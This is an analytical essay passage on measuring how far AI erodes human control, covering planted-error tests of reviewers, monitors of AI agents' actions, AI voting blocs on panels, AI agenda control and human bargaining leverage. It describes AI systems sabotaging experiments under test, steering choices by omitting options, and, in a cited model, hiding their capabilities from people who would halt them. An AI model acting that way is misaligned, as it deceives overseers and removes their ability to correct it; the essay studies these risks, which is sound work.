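The test works only if the planted errors resemble the mistakes that matter. An office that plants only overpayments would not learn whether reviewers catch wrongful refusals, which are easier to miss because some claimants never appeal. Reviewers should not know when they are being tested, and someone has to intercept the planted cases before they affect a real claimant.

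Chan and colleagues propose a complementary check that uses real mistakes. A company would randomly sample AI's output and record what kind of human review each item had, what defects it contained, how serious they were and when anyone found them. This sampling can find errors that nobody thought to plant. It can also miss some, since existing checks may be better at catching the kinds of mistakes people make than the kinds AI makes. Software that tracks how staff spend their time would also help show when someone approved work without reading it, such as a caseworker who approves a 40-page claim in ten seconds.

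Reviewers may stop checking because there is too much to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more of it. A company in that position can hire reviewers, slow down, automate the review or check less carefully. Anthropic uses automated monitors, which IT之家 reports flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' activity each week, and people review roughly the 50 with the highest priority. Another monitor, which can stop an action before an agent takes it, blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026.

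That tiny percentage is ambiguous in the same way as a caseworker's override rate, since it could reflect well-behaved agents or a monitor that misses a lot. Chan and colleagues suggest applying the planted-error test to AI oversight by instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws in a controlled environment, then measuring how many attempts the company catches. However, a system told to misbehave may do so differently from one that misbehaves without being told to.

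### Whether any share marks lost control

People can keep full control even when AI makes a high share of decisions. E-mail filters sort nearly all incoming messages, but few people would say they had lost control of their correspondence, because they can check the spam folder or turn the filter off. The benefits office could delegate all its claims to AI while keeping trained reserve staff, a working manual process and a minister who can end the contract. Claimants might still be worse off, but the office could change course.

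People who delegate more to AI can also have a better command of the work. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that an expert's instruction typically led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice's. Sessions in which the user showed at least an intermediate grasp of the task met the strictest standard of success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. A measure that counted every action by Claude as lost human influence would rank the experts as the most disempowered users. The study covered only sessions in which people interacted with the tool, so it provides little evidence about agents that run unattended.

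Control can also disappear when AI makes only a small share of decisions. AI might decide just 5% of the office's claims, but those could be the emergency payments, with nobody else having access to the records needed to make them. Or AI might decide no claims but choose which ones reach a caseworker, and a count of final decisions would miss that influence.

The best argument for treating 100% as special is that it would leave people with nothing to decide. That would be true if the count covered every decision, including whether to keep the AI system, change its instructions or switch it off. But keeping one such decision could preserve control, as it does for a ruler who delegates everything except the power to dismiss ministers. If AI made 999,999 of a million decisions and people kept only an effective power to switch it off, AI's share would be 99.9999%. Losing that power would raise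 the share by only 0.0001 percentage points, but people would lose control because of which decision they had given up.

Chan and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI research. A company could automate most of its work but still depend on people for one task, such as setting the overall direction. Automating that last task might greatly accelerate progress, yet the metrics would hardly change. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the choice of research direction as an example of a consequential decision that could pass to AI as it moves from collaborating to leading.

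No share of decisions made by AI marks lost control by itself. A regulator may still set a limit, for instance because claimants have a right to a human decision, but that limit would reflect a judgement about what people value. An office could reach it and still be able to change course.

### Share as an early warning

The argument for still tracking decision share is that it is cheap to measure and can rise before the more serious losses occur. Offices already log who closes each claim, whereas testing whether staff could take the work back takes time and money. In the benefits office, AI's share of decisions had reached 50% after two years, and 40 caseworkers still decided claims unaided. A manager who investigated then could have kept ten times as many practised staff as the office had two years later.

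Chan and colleagues point out that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, because they record automation that has already happened. These metrics can still give early warning of harms that develop after delegation, such as approvers losing their skill. They would be too late to warn of a harm that occurs at the moment of delegation, such as giving a supplier the power to rewrite the rules.

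The speed at which AI's share of decisions changes may be more informative than the share itself. By Anthropic's own grading, Claude went from leading under 1% of the company's research work to leading 26% in about six months. That does not establish that Anthropic's researchers lost control, but a regulator could reasonably respond by asking for the results of tests with planted errors and a list of the decisions that people still made. Waiting for the share to reach a round number such as 50% would serve no purpose.

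The share is useful as a warning only if the counting rule stays the same from year to year, and the office should publish the number of decisions people still make beside it. A rise from 90% to 99% increases AI's part by a tenth but cuts people's part by nine tenths. The same cut could happen in the benefits office while the recorded share stayed at 90%, if caseworkers who once read all 1,000 of their claims gradually stopped reading 900 of them. Planted errors would reveal the change if the office ran the test on a schedule rather than waiting for the share to rise.

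## Finding out which groups can decide without the others

Decision share works best when one person or one AI system makes each decision. But groups such as courts, company boards and parliaments make many of the most important decisions. In these groups, the most important questions are whether the AI members can win a vote without human support, and whether the human members can win one without AI support. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, measure influence this way in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision.

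### Decisive and minimal coalitions

A decisive coalition is a group whose members, if they agree, settle the outcome whatever everyone else wants. In *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, Grossi (2021) defines a coalition as decisive for option x over option y if the whole body ranks x above y whenever every member of the coalition does. The coalition is decisive in general if this holds for every pair. The distinction is useful because some groups can block a change but cannot make one.

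A decisive coalition is minimal if no smaller group within it is decisive. On a five-member panel that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition. Four members are decisive too, but one of them could leave and the other three would still be decisive. There are ten ways to choose three members from five, so the panel has ten minimal coalitions.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

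- **The distribution of decisive coalitions**: which groups have the power to settle outcomes.
- **The size of minimal coalitions**: how few members can settle an outcome.
- **The composition of minimal coalitions**: how many of those members are people and how many are AI systems.

They also describe three ways people lose influence. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people hold deciding roles. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

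An assessor needs more than one metric because human influence can shrink in different ways, which affect different metrics. If an office cuts a panel from five people to one, the size of a minimal coalition falls from three to one, although every member is still human. Giving one of the five seats to an AI system instead leaves the size at three and changes only the composition.

### The appeals panel

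Suppose claimants at the benefits office can appeal to a panel of five people, and the office replaces the panel members one at a time with AI systems. Assume the AI members always vote together, as they might if they all ran on the same model with the same instructions.

| AI seats | AI's share of seats | Minimal majorities made up only of people | Who can decide alone by majority | Who can decide alone if four votes are needed |
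|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | People | People |
| 1 | 20% | 4 | People | People, if all four agree |
| 2 | 40% | 1 | People, if all three agree | Neither |
| 3 | 60% | 0 | AI | Neither |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | AI | AI |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | AI | AI |

Each replacement raises AI's share of the seats by 20 percentage points, but under majority rule the third matters far more than the others. The people on the panel can win every appeal on which they agree while AI holds two seats, but once it holds three, they can't win any appeal that the AI members oppose, and the last two replacements don't change that.

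The composition metric gives some warning, because the number of all-human minimal majorities drops from ten to four to one before it reaches zero. When only one is left, the people must be unanimous to overrule the AI members, who need just one person to side with them.

Whether the loss looks sudden also depends on how the people vote. Suppose they vote independently and each is equally likely to go either way. The outcome the AI system favours would win 50% of the time if the system had no seats, 69% with one seat, 88% with two and 100% with three. An assessor who tracked how often AI was on the winning side would see a fairly steady rise, while one who asked whether a united group of people could overrule AI would see a single drop at the third seat. The second test is better for someone worried about correcting mistakes, because a serious mistake might unite the human members.

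### When neither side can decide

Requiring four votes delays AI's ability to decide alone until it holds four seats. But people lose their ability to decide alone sooner, when AI takes its second seat instead of its third. While AI holds two or three seats, neither side can decide without votes from the other.

Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, separates the power to start an action, the power to prevent one, and the power of the whole body to act. His method counts every possible group of voters once. Under majority rule, 16 of the panel's 32 possible groups (including the empty one) have enough votes to carry a proposal. If the rule requires four votes, only 6 groups have enough. Coleman found that the United Nations Security Council's original structure nearly immobilised it, and that adding members later further reduced its power to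 act.

If a panel cannot reach four votes, the result in Grossi's version of the rule is a tie between the two options. A real office would need a default so that the claimant gets an answer, and would probably let the original refusal stand. Two votes would then be enough to keep a refusal in place, so the two AI members would be decisive for upholding a refusal over overturning it, though not for the reverse. The three people could also uphold a refusal alone, but they would need an AI vote to overturn one. If an AI system made the original decision, people could not correct it without AI's agreement, even though they hold 60% of the seats.

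A high quota stops a narrow AI majority from imposing new decisions, but it protects people much less if the default is already the outcome AI would choose.

### Who is really behind a vote

The panel example assumes two sides, and an assessor should check that they exist. AI members from different companies might disagree, so two people could win by persuading one of them. The AI members might also follow instructions that a minister can rewrite. The minister would then control the panel through its three AI seats, and the claimants would have lost influence to a person.

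The people on the panel may not be independent either. If a human member always copies the two AI members, AI in effect has three votes, although the panel's formal membership has not changed. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of task one AI system handles.

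Voting records alone can suggest that the wrong party is in control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes a hypothetical conformist called Zelig who joins a committee of three and adopts the preferences of whoever is nearby. Since Zelig always agrees with at least one colleague, he is always in the majority. He therefore counts as a "dictator" in the economist Kenneth Arrow's technical sense, although he controls nothing. A panel member who copies the AI system could be in the majority just as often. To find out who follows whom, the office could ask people to write down their view of each appeal before they learn how the AI members would vote.

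### Choosing the options instead of voting

AI systems can also determine an outcome without a vote. Suppose three managers at the benefits office, all human, have money for one improvement: more caseworkers, a telephone line or larger emergency payments. Their rankings are:

- First manager: caseworkers, telephone line, payments
- Second manager: telephone line, payments, caseworkers
- Third manager: payments, caseworkers, telephone line

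Two of the three prefer caseworkers to the telephone line, two prefer the telephone line to payments, and two prefer payments to caseworkers. The majority's preferences go round in a circle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If the managers vote on two options and then put the winner against the remaining one, the result depends entirely on the order:

| First vote | Second vote | Final choice |
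|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers beat telephone line | Payments beat caseworkers | Payments |
| Telephone line beats payments | Caseworkers beat telephone line | Caseworkers |
| Payments beat caseworkers | Telephone line beats payments | Telephone line |

Whichever option enters the voting last wins, so an AI system that scheduled the votes could choose any of the three results. The record would still show that people cast every vote.

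The managers could resist by voting tactically. In the first order, the first manager, who likes payments least, could vote at the start for the telephone line, which would then beat payments. But if all three managers voted tactically and knew each other's rankings, each order would still lead to a different winner, so the scheduler would only need to pick a different order to get the same result.

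The order of the votes doesn't always decide the outcome, though. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the preferences in Condorcet's example are not "single-peaked". Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along one scale and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If the managers had single-peaked preferences about whether to hire 5, 10 or 20 caseworkers, and each favoured a different number, 10 would win whatever the order of the votes.

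An AI system could control the agenda by leaving an option out, even if the managers' preferences did not form a circle. If it never mentioned 10, the managers would have to choose between 5 and 20. Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded. For the same reason, agenda control would be hard to detect in any record of votes.

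An assessor can look for missing options directly. Boudreaux says he writes out his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything, because he expects to accept whatever it gives him. Similarly, the office could have staff list their own options first for a random sample of decisions, then compare them with the AI system's. It should also find out who drew up the options before the AI system did, since civil servants have long done this for ministers. A minister who used to depend on officials' shortlists and now depends on an AI system's may have lost less influence than the officials have.

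### The end state, and whether people could return from it

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state for the loss of influence, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. If the AI members of the appeals panel count as one bloc, the panel reaches this state for appeals once AIs hold three seats, because the bloc can then win alone and no group can win without it. Under the written rules, however, any three members can still win, so the panel still has ten minimal coalitions. An assessor has to say whether they are counting coalitions by the written rules or by how members actually vote. Coleman warned that the power people have under the rules is not enough to predict their behaviour.

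Social choice theorists had studied a similar structure long before. The philosopher Allan Gibbard described oligarchies, groups whose members get their way whenever they all agree and can each block a result alone. The mathematical paper *Arrovian juntas* also uses "oligarchy" for a minimal decisive set whose members each hold a veto.

This structure doesn't have to involve AI or exclude anyone. A jury of 12 that must be unanimous has only one minimal coalition, which is all 12 jurors. But if AI systems from five companies filled the appeals panel and voted independently, the panel would have ten minimal coalitions and no human members. Distance from the end state is therefore a poor guide to human influence unless the assessor also reports who belongs to the coalitions.

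Moon and Boudreaux describe the end state as a "point of irreversibility". The coalition structure alone does not show that the panel has reached that point. The AI bloc is decisive for every appeal, but it has no say over its own membership. A minister who appoints the panel could order the office to replace one of the three AI members with a person. The people on the panel could then win whenever they agree, as they could before the third AI member joined.

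The claim is stronger if "all choices" includes the choice of members and voting rules, because people would then need the bloc's consent to regain the power to decide lawfully. But Arrow's framework, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, takes a fixed set of people and a fixed set of options. Moon and Boudreaux add AI systems to the deciding groups and track how the coalitions change. Comparing the coalitions can show when people lost the power to decide, but to tell whether they could get it back, we would also need to know who can change the group.

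In the interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why the loss could be irreversible: AI systems would have to decide to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. These reasons are plausible, but they don't follow from the mathematics of coalitions.

The need for AI's consent is a barrier only if AI systems control the rules or can resist a change to them. People can lose the skill to decide however many seats AI holds. A panel with five AI members might have experienced people on call, while a panel with one might have four human members who no longer know benefits law. High costs make the change "irreversible" only in the weaker sense that people could return but no institution would pay for it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend separately assessing whether organisations could restore human decision-making.

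The model gives an exact threshold for the appeals panel, given its voting rule and voting blocs. Past that threshold, people can no longer win a vote without AI's support. Whether they can ever change the panel back depends on who appoints it and who could still do the work.

### Markets and culture

Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics apply to a wide variety of decision-making processes. The metrics are easiest to apply to a body with a list of members, a set of options and a rule for combining votes, such as a court or a parliament. Markets have no such rule. The price of bread, for example, results from the separate choices of farmers, bakers and shoppers.

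An assessor could stretch the definition and call a group of shoppers decisive if their boycott would force a company to change a product. The number of shoppers needed would depend on how long they could hold out and how much the company earned elsewhere, so estimating it would be more like studying a negotiation than an election. The definition fits culture even less well. Kulveit and colleagues include artistic creation and companionship among the roles in which AI could displace people, and no group decides by vote which songs people like or whom they confide in.

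Even where people vote, they can also lose influence that the model doesn't measure. If a state stopped needing its people's work and taxes, people would lose the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But any majority of voters could still win an election, so the number of decisive coalitions among voters would not change.

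## Estimating the bargaining leverage people still have

After four years, a strike by all the benefits office's caseworkers would hold up one decision in ten. That figure measures only how much of the work people still do. Their leverage also depends on how quickly the office could replace them, which counts of claims or votes don't measure.

### Leverage as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and says this power equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when B has a stronger desire for something A provides, and less when B can get it more easily elsewhere, taking into account the drawbacks of the alternatives.

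Emerson gives the example of two children who are each other's only playmate and so have equal power. A third child then moves to the neighbourhood and befriends only the first. The second child is as good a playmate as before, but Emerson predicts that the first will slowly come to dominate. Caseworkers are in the second child's position once an AI system that can decide claims comes on the market, and they lose leverage even if the office has not yet delegated any claims to it.

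One way to estimate the force of a strike is to work out the backlog that would build up before replacements could start:

| | Replacements start after three months | AI could take over in a day |
|---|---|---|
| People decide 10,000 claims a month | 30,000 claims | About 330 claims |
| People decide 1,000 claims a month | 3,000 claims | About 33 claims |

Cutting the caseworkers' workload by nine tenths makes the backlog ten times smaller. Having an AI system ready to step in makes it 90 times smaller but would not change decision share.

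The staff's leverage therefore depends on why people still decide the last 1,000 claims. If the AI system handles these claims badly, a strike could leave thousands of claimants waiting, perhaps including those in the most trouble. If people decide them only because nobody has moved them to the system yet, a strike would achieve little.

Port security guards in southern California were in the first kind of position in 2026. About 250 of them control who enters the terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach. MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026) reports that they make up about 2% of the workers, but that the employers' association said a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the cargo. Reuters' *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026) reports that the association offered to raise average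 annual earnings for full-time guards from more than $170,000 to $198,000. The two sides reached a tentative agreement in November.

Some of the guards' leverage may have depended on other workers. Schuler (2026) notes in *Strike Threat Looms at Eight Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Terminals* that the disruption could spread if other maritime workers declined to cross the picket lines, and the guards' union had asked them for support. If machines replaced those workers, the guards could lose leverage even if their own jobs didn't change.

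### What each side has if talks fail

Bargaining theory makes the idea of dependence more exact. Each party has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. In John Nash's 1950 solution, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points. If they have equal bargaining power and are dividing something like money, they split the gain from agreeing equally.

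Suppose the caseworkers and the office can together produce something worth 100, and the caseworkers could earn 20 elsewhere.

| Situation | Staff have if talks fail | Office has if talks fail | Gain from agreeing | Staff get | Office gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office has no substitute for its staff | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| An AI system could do most of the work | 20 | 70 | 10 | 25 | 75 |
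| The same, but staff could impose costs of 20 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 35 | 65 |

The staff do the same work in every row. Their share of the proceeds falls from 60 to 25 because the office could now manage without them. It rises to 35 if they can make a breakdown in negotiations expensive for the office, for instance by going to court. An assessor therefore has to consider both how much the office needs the staff and how much they could harm it if negotiations fail.

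An agreement guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if talks failed. If one side could then take things from the other, the weaker side may accept terms that leave it worse off than if the two had never met. Mohseni (2026) builds a model of people and AI on this idea in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*.

### Deriving a threshold

Mohseni asks under what conditions people could stay better off than they were before AI if the AI they deal with does not care about them. The model mostly treats all AI systems as one party. Mohseni assumes only that these systems act as if they had goals, which may differ from people's, and makes no claim about what goes on inside them. If people and AI fail to agree, they stop cooperating, which need not mean war.

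The argument has five steps:

1. **The share people need.** People get a share x of all resources and AI gets the rest, 1 − x. People's welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. To reach that level again they need sx = 1. The share that restores it, x_h, is therefore 1/s. If AI makes resources four times as productive, x_h = 1/4.
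2. **What AI produces with people's help.** AI's output is κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, as long as people get enough to sustain their labour and institutions.
3. **What AI has without them.** If cooperation ends, AI keeps all the resources but produces only a fraction θ of what it could have, or κθ. A θ of 0 means that AI depends on people completely, and a θ of 1 means that it does not need them. People may also be able to destroy some output, γκ, which leaves AI with κ(θ − γ).
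4. **The most AI would give up.** AI gains from an agreement only if κ(1 − x) > κ(θ − γ). The κ cancels, which leaves x < 1 − θ + γ.
5. **The condition.** People end up better off than before only if x is above x_h. An agreement that does this and that AI would also accept can therefore exist only if:

x_h < 1 − θ + γ

On the right-hand side, 1 − θ is AI's dependence on people and γ is the cost they can impose. If sustaining human labour takes more than x_h, meeting this condition may not be enough. Suppose it takes no more than a quarter of resources. With s = 4, people then need more than 0.25, and an acceptable agreement exists whenever the largest share AI would give up is above that:

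| AI's independence, θ | Limit on people's share if they can impose no costs (γ = 0) | Limit if they can impose some (γ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |

The threshold is θ = 0.75 if people can impose no costs and θ = 0.85 if they can impose costs worth a tenth of AI's potential output. Leverage declines smoothly, but past the threshold no bargain can give people what they had before.

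The threshold comes from the standard Mohseni chose, people's welfare before AI, and not from a change in AI's behaviour at that point, so it is a utility threshold in Martin and colleagues' sense. If people would accept half their old welfare, they would need a share of only about 0.095, and the threshold with γ = 0 would move from 0.75 to about 0.9. The hope that people and AI will both benefit from each other implies the pre-AI standard, but Mohseni does not argue that it is the right one.

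### What the threshold leaves out

Because κ cancels, making an AI system more capable doesn't change the condition if the system still depends on people as much as before. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how far AI depends on people as well as what it can do. Capability still matters indirectly, because γ is a fraction of AI's output. If people can cause damage worth 10 when AI's output is 100, γ is 0.1. If output grows to 1,000 and the damage people can cause stays the same, γ falls to 0.01 and the threshold drops from 0.85 to 0.76.

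People may also fall below their old welfare long before the threshold, because the condition only establishes that a good enough agreement exists. An AI system with nearly all the bargaining power would give people only enough to keep them working or to match what they would have if talks failed. In Mohseni's main illustration, x_h is 1/3, so a good enough agreement remains possible until θ reaches about 0.67. But people fall below their old welfare when θ is about 0.34, because AI's bargaining power and the harm a breakdown would do to people both grow as θ rises.

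Mohseni also tried more than 16,000 combinations of assumptions. The condition for a mutually beneficial agreement held in 62% of them, but people and an indifferent AI reached such an agreement in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities. They do suggest that an assessor should treat θ = 0.75 as an outer limit, not a safe level.

Mohseni assumes that θ will rise, on the grounds that AI may learn to do all human work and robots may learn to build and maintain the computers AI runs on. The model does not establish that θ will rise. If the economy keeps producing new tasks that only people can do, AI might never become independent enough to cross the threshold. Mohseni gives no estimate of θ for any real economy.

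### Suppliers who can be undercut

AI could depend on people completely and still leave most of them without leverage. Suppose the law requires a human reviewer for every benefits claim, and several agencies can supply equally good reviewers. If one agency asks for more than its reviewers could get elsewhere (its disagreement point), another can ask for slightly less and win the contract. The agencies keep undercutting each other until none gets more than its disagreement point. Mohseni proves this for two or more identical groups.

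People can escape this by bargaining together. Emerson lists coalitions among four ways to correct an imbalance of power, with organised labour as an example. The other three are wanting the other side's goods less, finding another source for them, and making the other side value the relationship more. The port guards benefited from bargaining through one union because terminal owners could not easily play them off against each other. If each terminal had hired its guards from competing agencies, the guards might have done the same essential job for much less.

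Averaging leverage across all of humanity is therefore misleading. Mohseni models a group that makes up 5% of the population and controls something AI needs, such as computer chips. Even with no goodwill from AI, this group stays better off than before until θ reaches about 0.92. The other 95% already need a great deal of goodwill to stay better off when θ is 0.5. The gap results from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, which is reasonable for people who are easy to replace. Governments that control chips to keep AI in check may therefore preserve their own leverage but not that of their citizens.

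### Acting before leverage runs out

People who expect to lose leverage have a reason to use it early. The side whose power is growing can promise to keep today's terms, but it may have no reason to honour that promise once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain why a declining state may start a war that leaves both sides worse off.

Mohseni's version has two periods. After the first, people can halt the development of more independent AI and keep the terms they have, or let it continue and bargain again from a weaker position. They halt if they expect the second agreement to be worse. This can be wasteful, because more capable AI might have produced enough to leave both sides better off. In one computed example with an indifferent AI, people halted wastefully in 65% of the situations Mohseni examined. A binding promise about later terms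 would avoid the waste, but people would have to secure it while they still had leverage.

American dockworkers faced a similar choice over automation in 2024, when about 45,000 of them went on strike for three days at Atlantic and Gulf coast ports. The strike raised shipping prices and caused backlogs at about three dozen ports, according to Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract* (2025). The dockworkers returned to work with a 62% pay rise over six years, on condition that the two sides settle the automation dispute by mid-January.

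The union had declared that it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, The Maritime Executive reports, but it got only part of what it wanted. The contract bars fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction", according to Supply Chain Dive. Employers must also consult the union earlier before buying new technology. In return, a source told Fortune (2025), the ports would have more freedom to modernise but would have to hire new workers when they did.

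The dockworkers did roughly what the theory predicts when they used the leverage they had in 2024 to limit machines that could have reduced it later. But the ban expires with the contract in September 2030, and a terminal with very few workers would not be "devoid of human interaction". The union also had political help, since Donald Trump met its leaders in December 2024, before taking office, and spoke out against port automation. The result doesn't show how much the strike alone would have won.

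### Whether states give more to people they need

The historical argument is that states treat people better when they need them as soldiers or taxpayers. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage tested part of this argument by comparing how top income-tax rates changed in countries that raised mass armies for the First World War and in countries that did not. Rates rose much more in the countries that mobilised. Comparing changes gives better evidence than comparing rates at a single date, because it accounts for where each country started.

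Scheve and Stasavage, however, attribute the rise in taxes on the rich to fairness. They argue that if the state conscripts ordinary men to fight, people feel it should ask more of the rich, some of whom profit from the war. A government that feared its own soldiers might have raised the same taxes, so tax rates alone cannot show which explanation is right. If fairness is the better explanation, people may keep some claim on the state even after it stops needing them, though it is not obvious what sacrifice would then support that claim.

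The link between armies and the vote is harder to test. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after two years of conscription. But Denmark and the Netherlands, which stayed neutral, also extended the vote to more people between 1915 and 1919.

Rentier states, which live largely on oil money, are the opposite case. Mohseni cites a 2001 study by Michael Ross, who examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over much longer periods to compare each with its own past, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make countries more authoritarian. Perhaps oil-rich countries differed from others in ways that had little to do with oil.

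Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over oil revenue that foreign companies had previously kept. That would fit the argument about leverage, because oil frees a government from its taxpayers only if the government receives the money. The reply is plausible, but it rests on a few decades in which much else changed. An assessor can reasonably treat the oil evidence as suggestive, but it is too weak to predict how far citizens' influence would fall.

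### What labour's share of income can reveal

Labour's share of income is the most readily available statistic on workers' economic position. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) uses a similar measure to define human economic power: human labour's share of total labour income, including payments for AI labour. This share falls smoothly from 1 to near 0 as AI does more of the work, with no threshold along the way. But this smooth decline depends on the assumption that human wages fall exponentially. In the paper's earlier production model, wages at first rise as AI labour grows, because human and AI labour complement each other.

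Labour's share of income in US nonfarm businesses was 66.2% in late 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% after 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). GDN Online reports that it was 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. An index in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell a further 0.7% in the third quarter, which implies a share of about 52.5%.

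Other measures give different levels. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Comparing that figure with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite would suggest a collapse that neither series shows.

Phillips connects the recent fall to labour's weaker bargaining position. That may be right, but GDN Online also lists globalisation and automation among the causes of this decades-long decline, so the figure does not isolate the effect of AI. More importantly, the share of income people receive differs from the share of output that would stop without them. Workers receive about half of income in these data, but power stations, chip factories and data centres would not run for long if everyone stayed at home. On that evidence θ is still low,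 but it could rise a great deal before the labour share reflected it, for example if firms had AI systems ready to replace workers but had not yet dismissed anyone.

### Four objections

The economics writer Noah Smith argues from comparative advantage that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. Computing power is limited, so it is best used where AI's advantage is greatest, which leaves other work to people. Mohseni accepts that people would then add something, which keeps θ below 1. But to stay as well off as before, people have to add more than the share they need, so 1 − θ must exceed x_h when they cannot impose costs. American horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but their work was worth less than the cost of keeping them, and Mohseni notes that most of the horse and mule population disappeared. Smith allows for an exception if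 it becomes profitable to use the energy that keeps people alive for more computing instead.

**Cheap abundance.** AI might make the economy so productive that people need only a tiny share of its output. In the model, this raises s and lowers x_h. Raising s from 4 to 10 moves the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9. But if AI needs nothing from people and they can impose no costs on it, even a tiny share is a loss to a system that does not care about them. Mohseni concedes that such a system might leave people alone if it wanted nothing they had. The danger is that it would outbid them for land, energy and materials, and technology can reduce the need for these only up to a point.

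**Property law.** The economist Robin Hanson argues that people could live on income from what they own, provided that everyone, including AI systems, accepts the same law. Mohseni replies that someone has to enforce that law, and if people cannot, they rely on the goodwill of whoever can. This reply may overlook that AI systems with different owners might need property law to deal with each other, and that seizing people's assets could undermine it. In the model, that would count as part of γ, and it need not shrink just because people become weaker. But legal systems have often protected some groups' property but not others', so AI systems could perhaps keep the law for themselves and exclude people.

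**AI as a tool.** If AI systems have no goals of their own, people need leverage over whoever owns or directs them. The same condition applies, with θ measuring how well the owners could manage without everyone else. It would probably reach the threshold sooner for some groups than others, since owners still need engineers to maintain their systems after they have stopped needing clerks. This version is more realistic for the benefits office, where the caseworkers are bargaining with a minister and a supplier rather than with software.

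Mohseni's threshold concerns only welfare. A kind AI system or a generous owner could keep people who had no leverage left above it, and those people would be lucky in Barry's terms.

### Estimating leverage in a real case

An assessor should begin by listing who bargains with whom, because each relationship has its own disagreement points. After four years, the benefits office deals with at least three parties:

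| Party | What the office needs from it | How the office could replace it | Costs it could impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Decisions on the claims people still handle | Extend the AI system or recruit | Strikes, legal action, publicity |
| Claimants | Very little from day to day | Not applicable | Appeals, court cases, votes, publicity |
| AI supplier | Decisions on 9,000 claims a month | Another supplier, or trained people | Higher prices, or a sudden stop |

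The office never depended on the claimants enough to give them much leverage. The caseworkers gave them some indirect protection, since a caseworker could refuse to apply an unlawful or cruel rule. Replacing the caseworkers may remove that protection without changing the claimants' legal rights. It also gives the supplier leverage over the office, and how much depends on whether staff could resume the work.

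For each party, the assessor can then estimate how long it would take to replace them and what the office would lose in the meantime. The office could run the AI system on a sample of closed claims of the kind people still handle, then compare its decisions with the correct ones. If the system did well, a strike by the people who handle those claims would put little pressure on the office. The supplier's contract should show whether the office could expand the service in a day or would have to negotiate first.

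Past disputes help show how much pressure people can exert. The assessor could check what each side asked for, what it conceded and whether anything has changed since. A court ruling that forced the office to repay claimants in 2024 is good evidence of legal leverage if the law and the legal aid budget have not changed. Pay is weaker evidence because high pay may reflect leverage, scarce skills or an old contract that the employer would no longer sign.

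A range, such as a replacement time of two to six weeks, is more defensible than a precise θ or γ, which these checks will not produce. The assessor should also report which party would suffer most during that time and ask what would shorten it, since one software update could remove most of the caseworkers' leverage overnight.

### Why leverage can look intact until someone tests it

Emerson points out that power becomes visible only when one party demands something the other does not want to give. If the office's union has made no serious demands for four years, managers may still consult it and raise pay with inflation. Neither side would know whether the staff could win anything against the office's wishes. A long contract can also hide a loss of leverage. If machines that could replace most dockworkers became available in 2027, the terms agreed in 2025 would still hold until 2030.

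The stronger side may also benefit from hiding its strength. Mohseni models an AI system that people would halt if they knew how capable it was. If concealment is easy and hard to detect, every highly capable system in the model hides its capability, including those that care about people. An employer could have a similar reason to stay quiet about software ready to replace its staff, at least until it has signed a contract with them. So "we could never manage without you" is poor evidence of leverage if the speaker gains from being believed.

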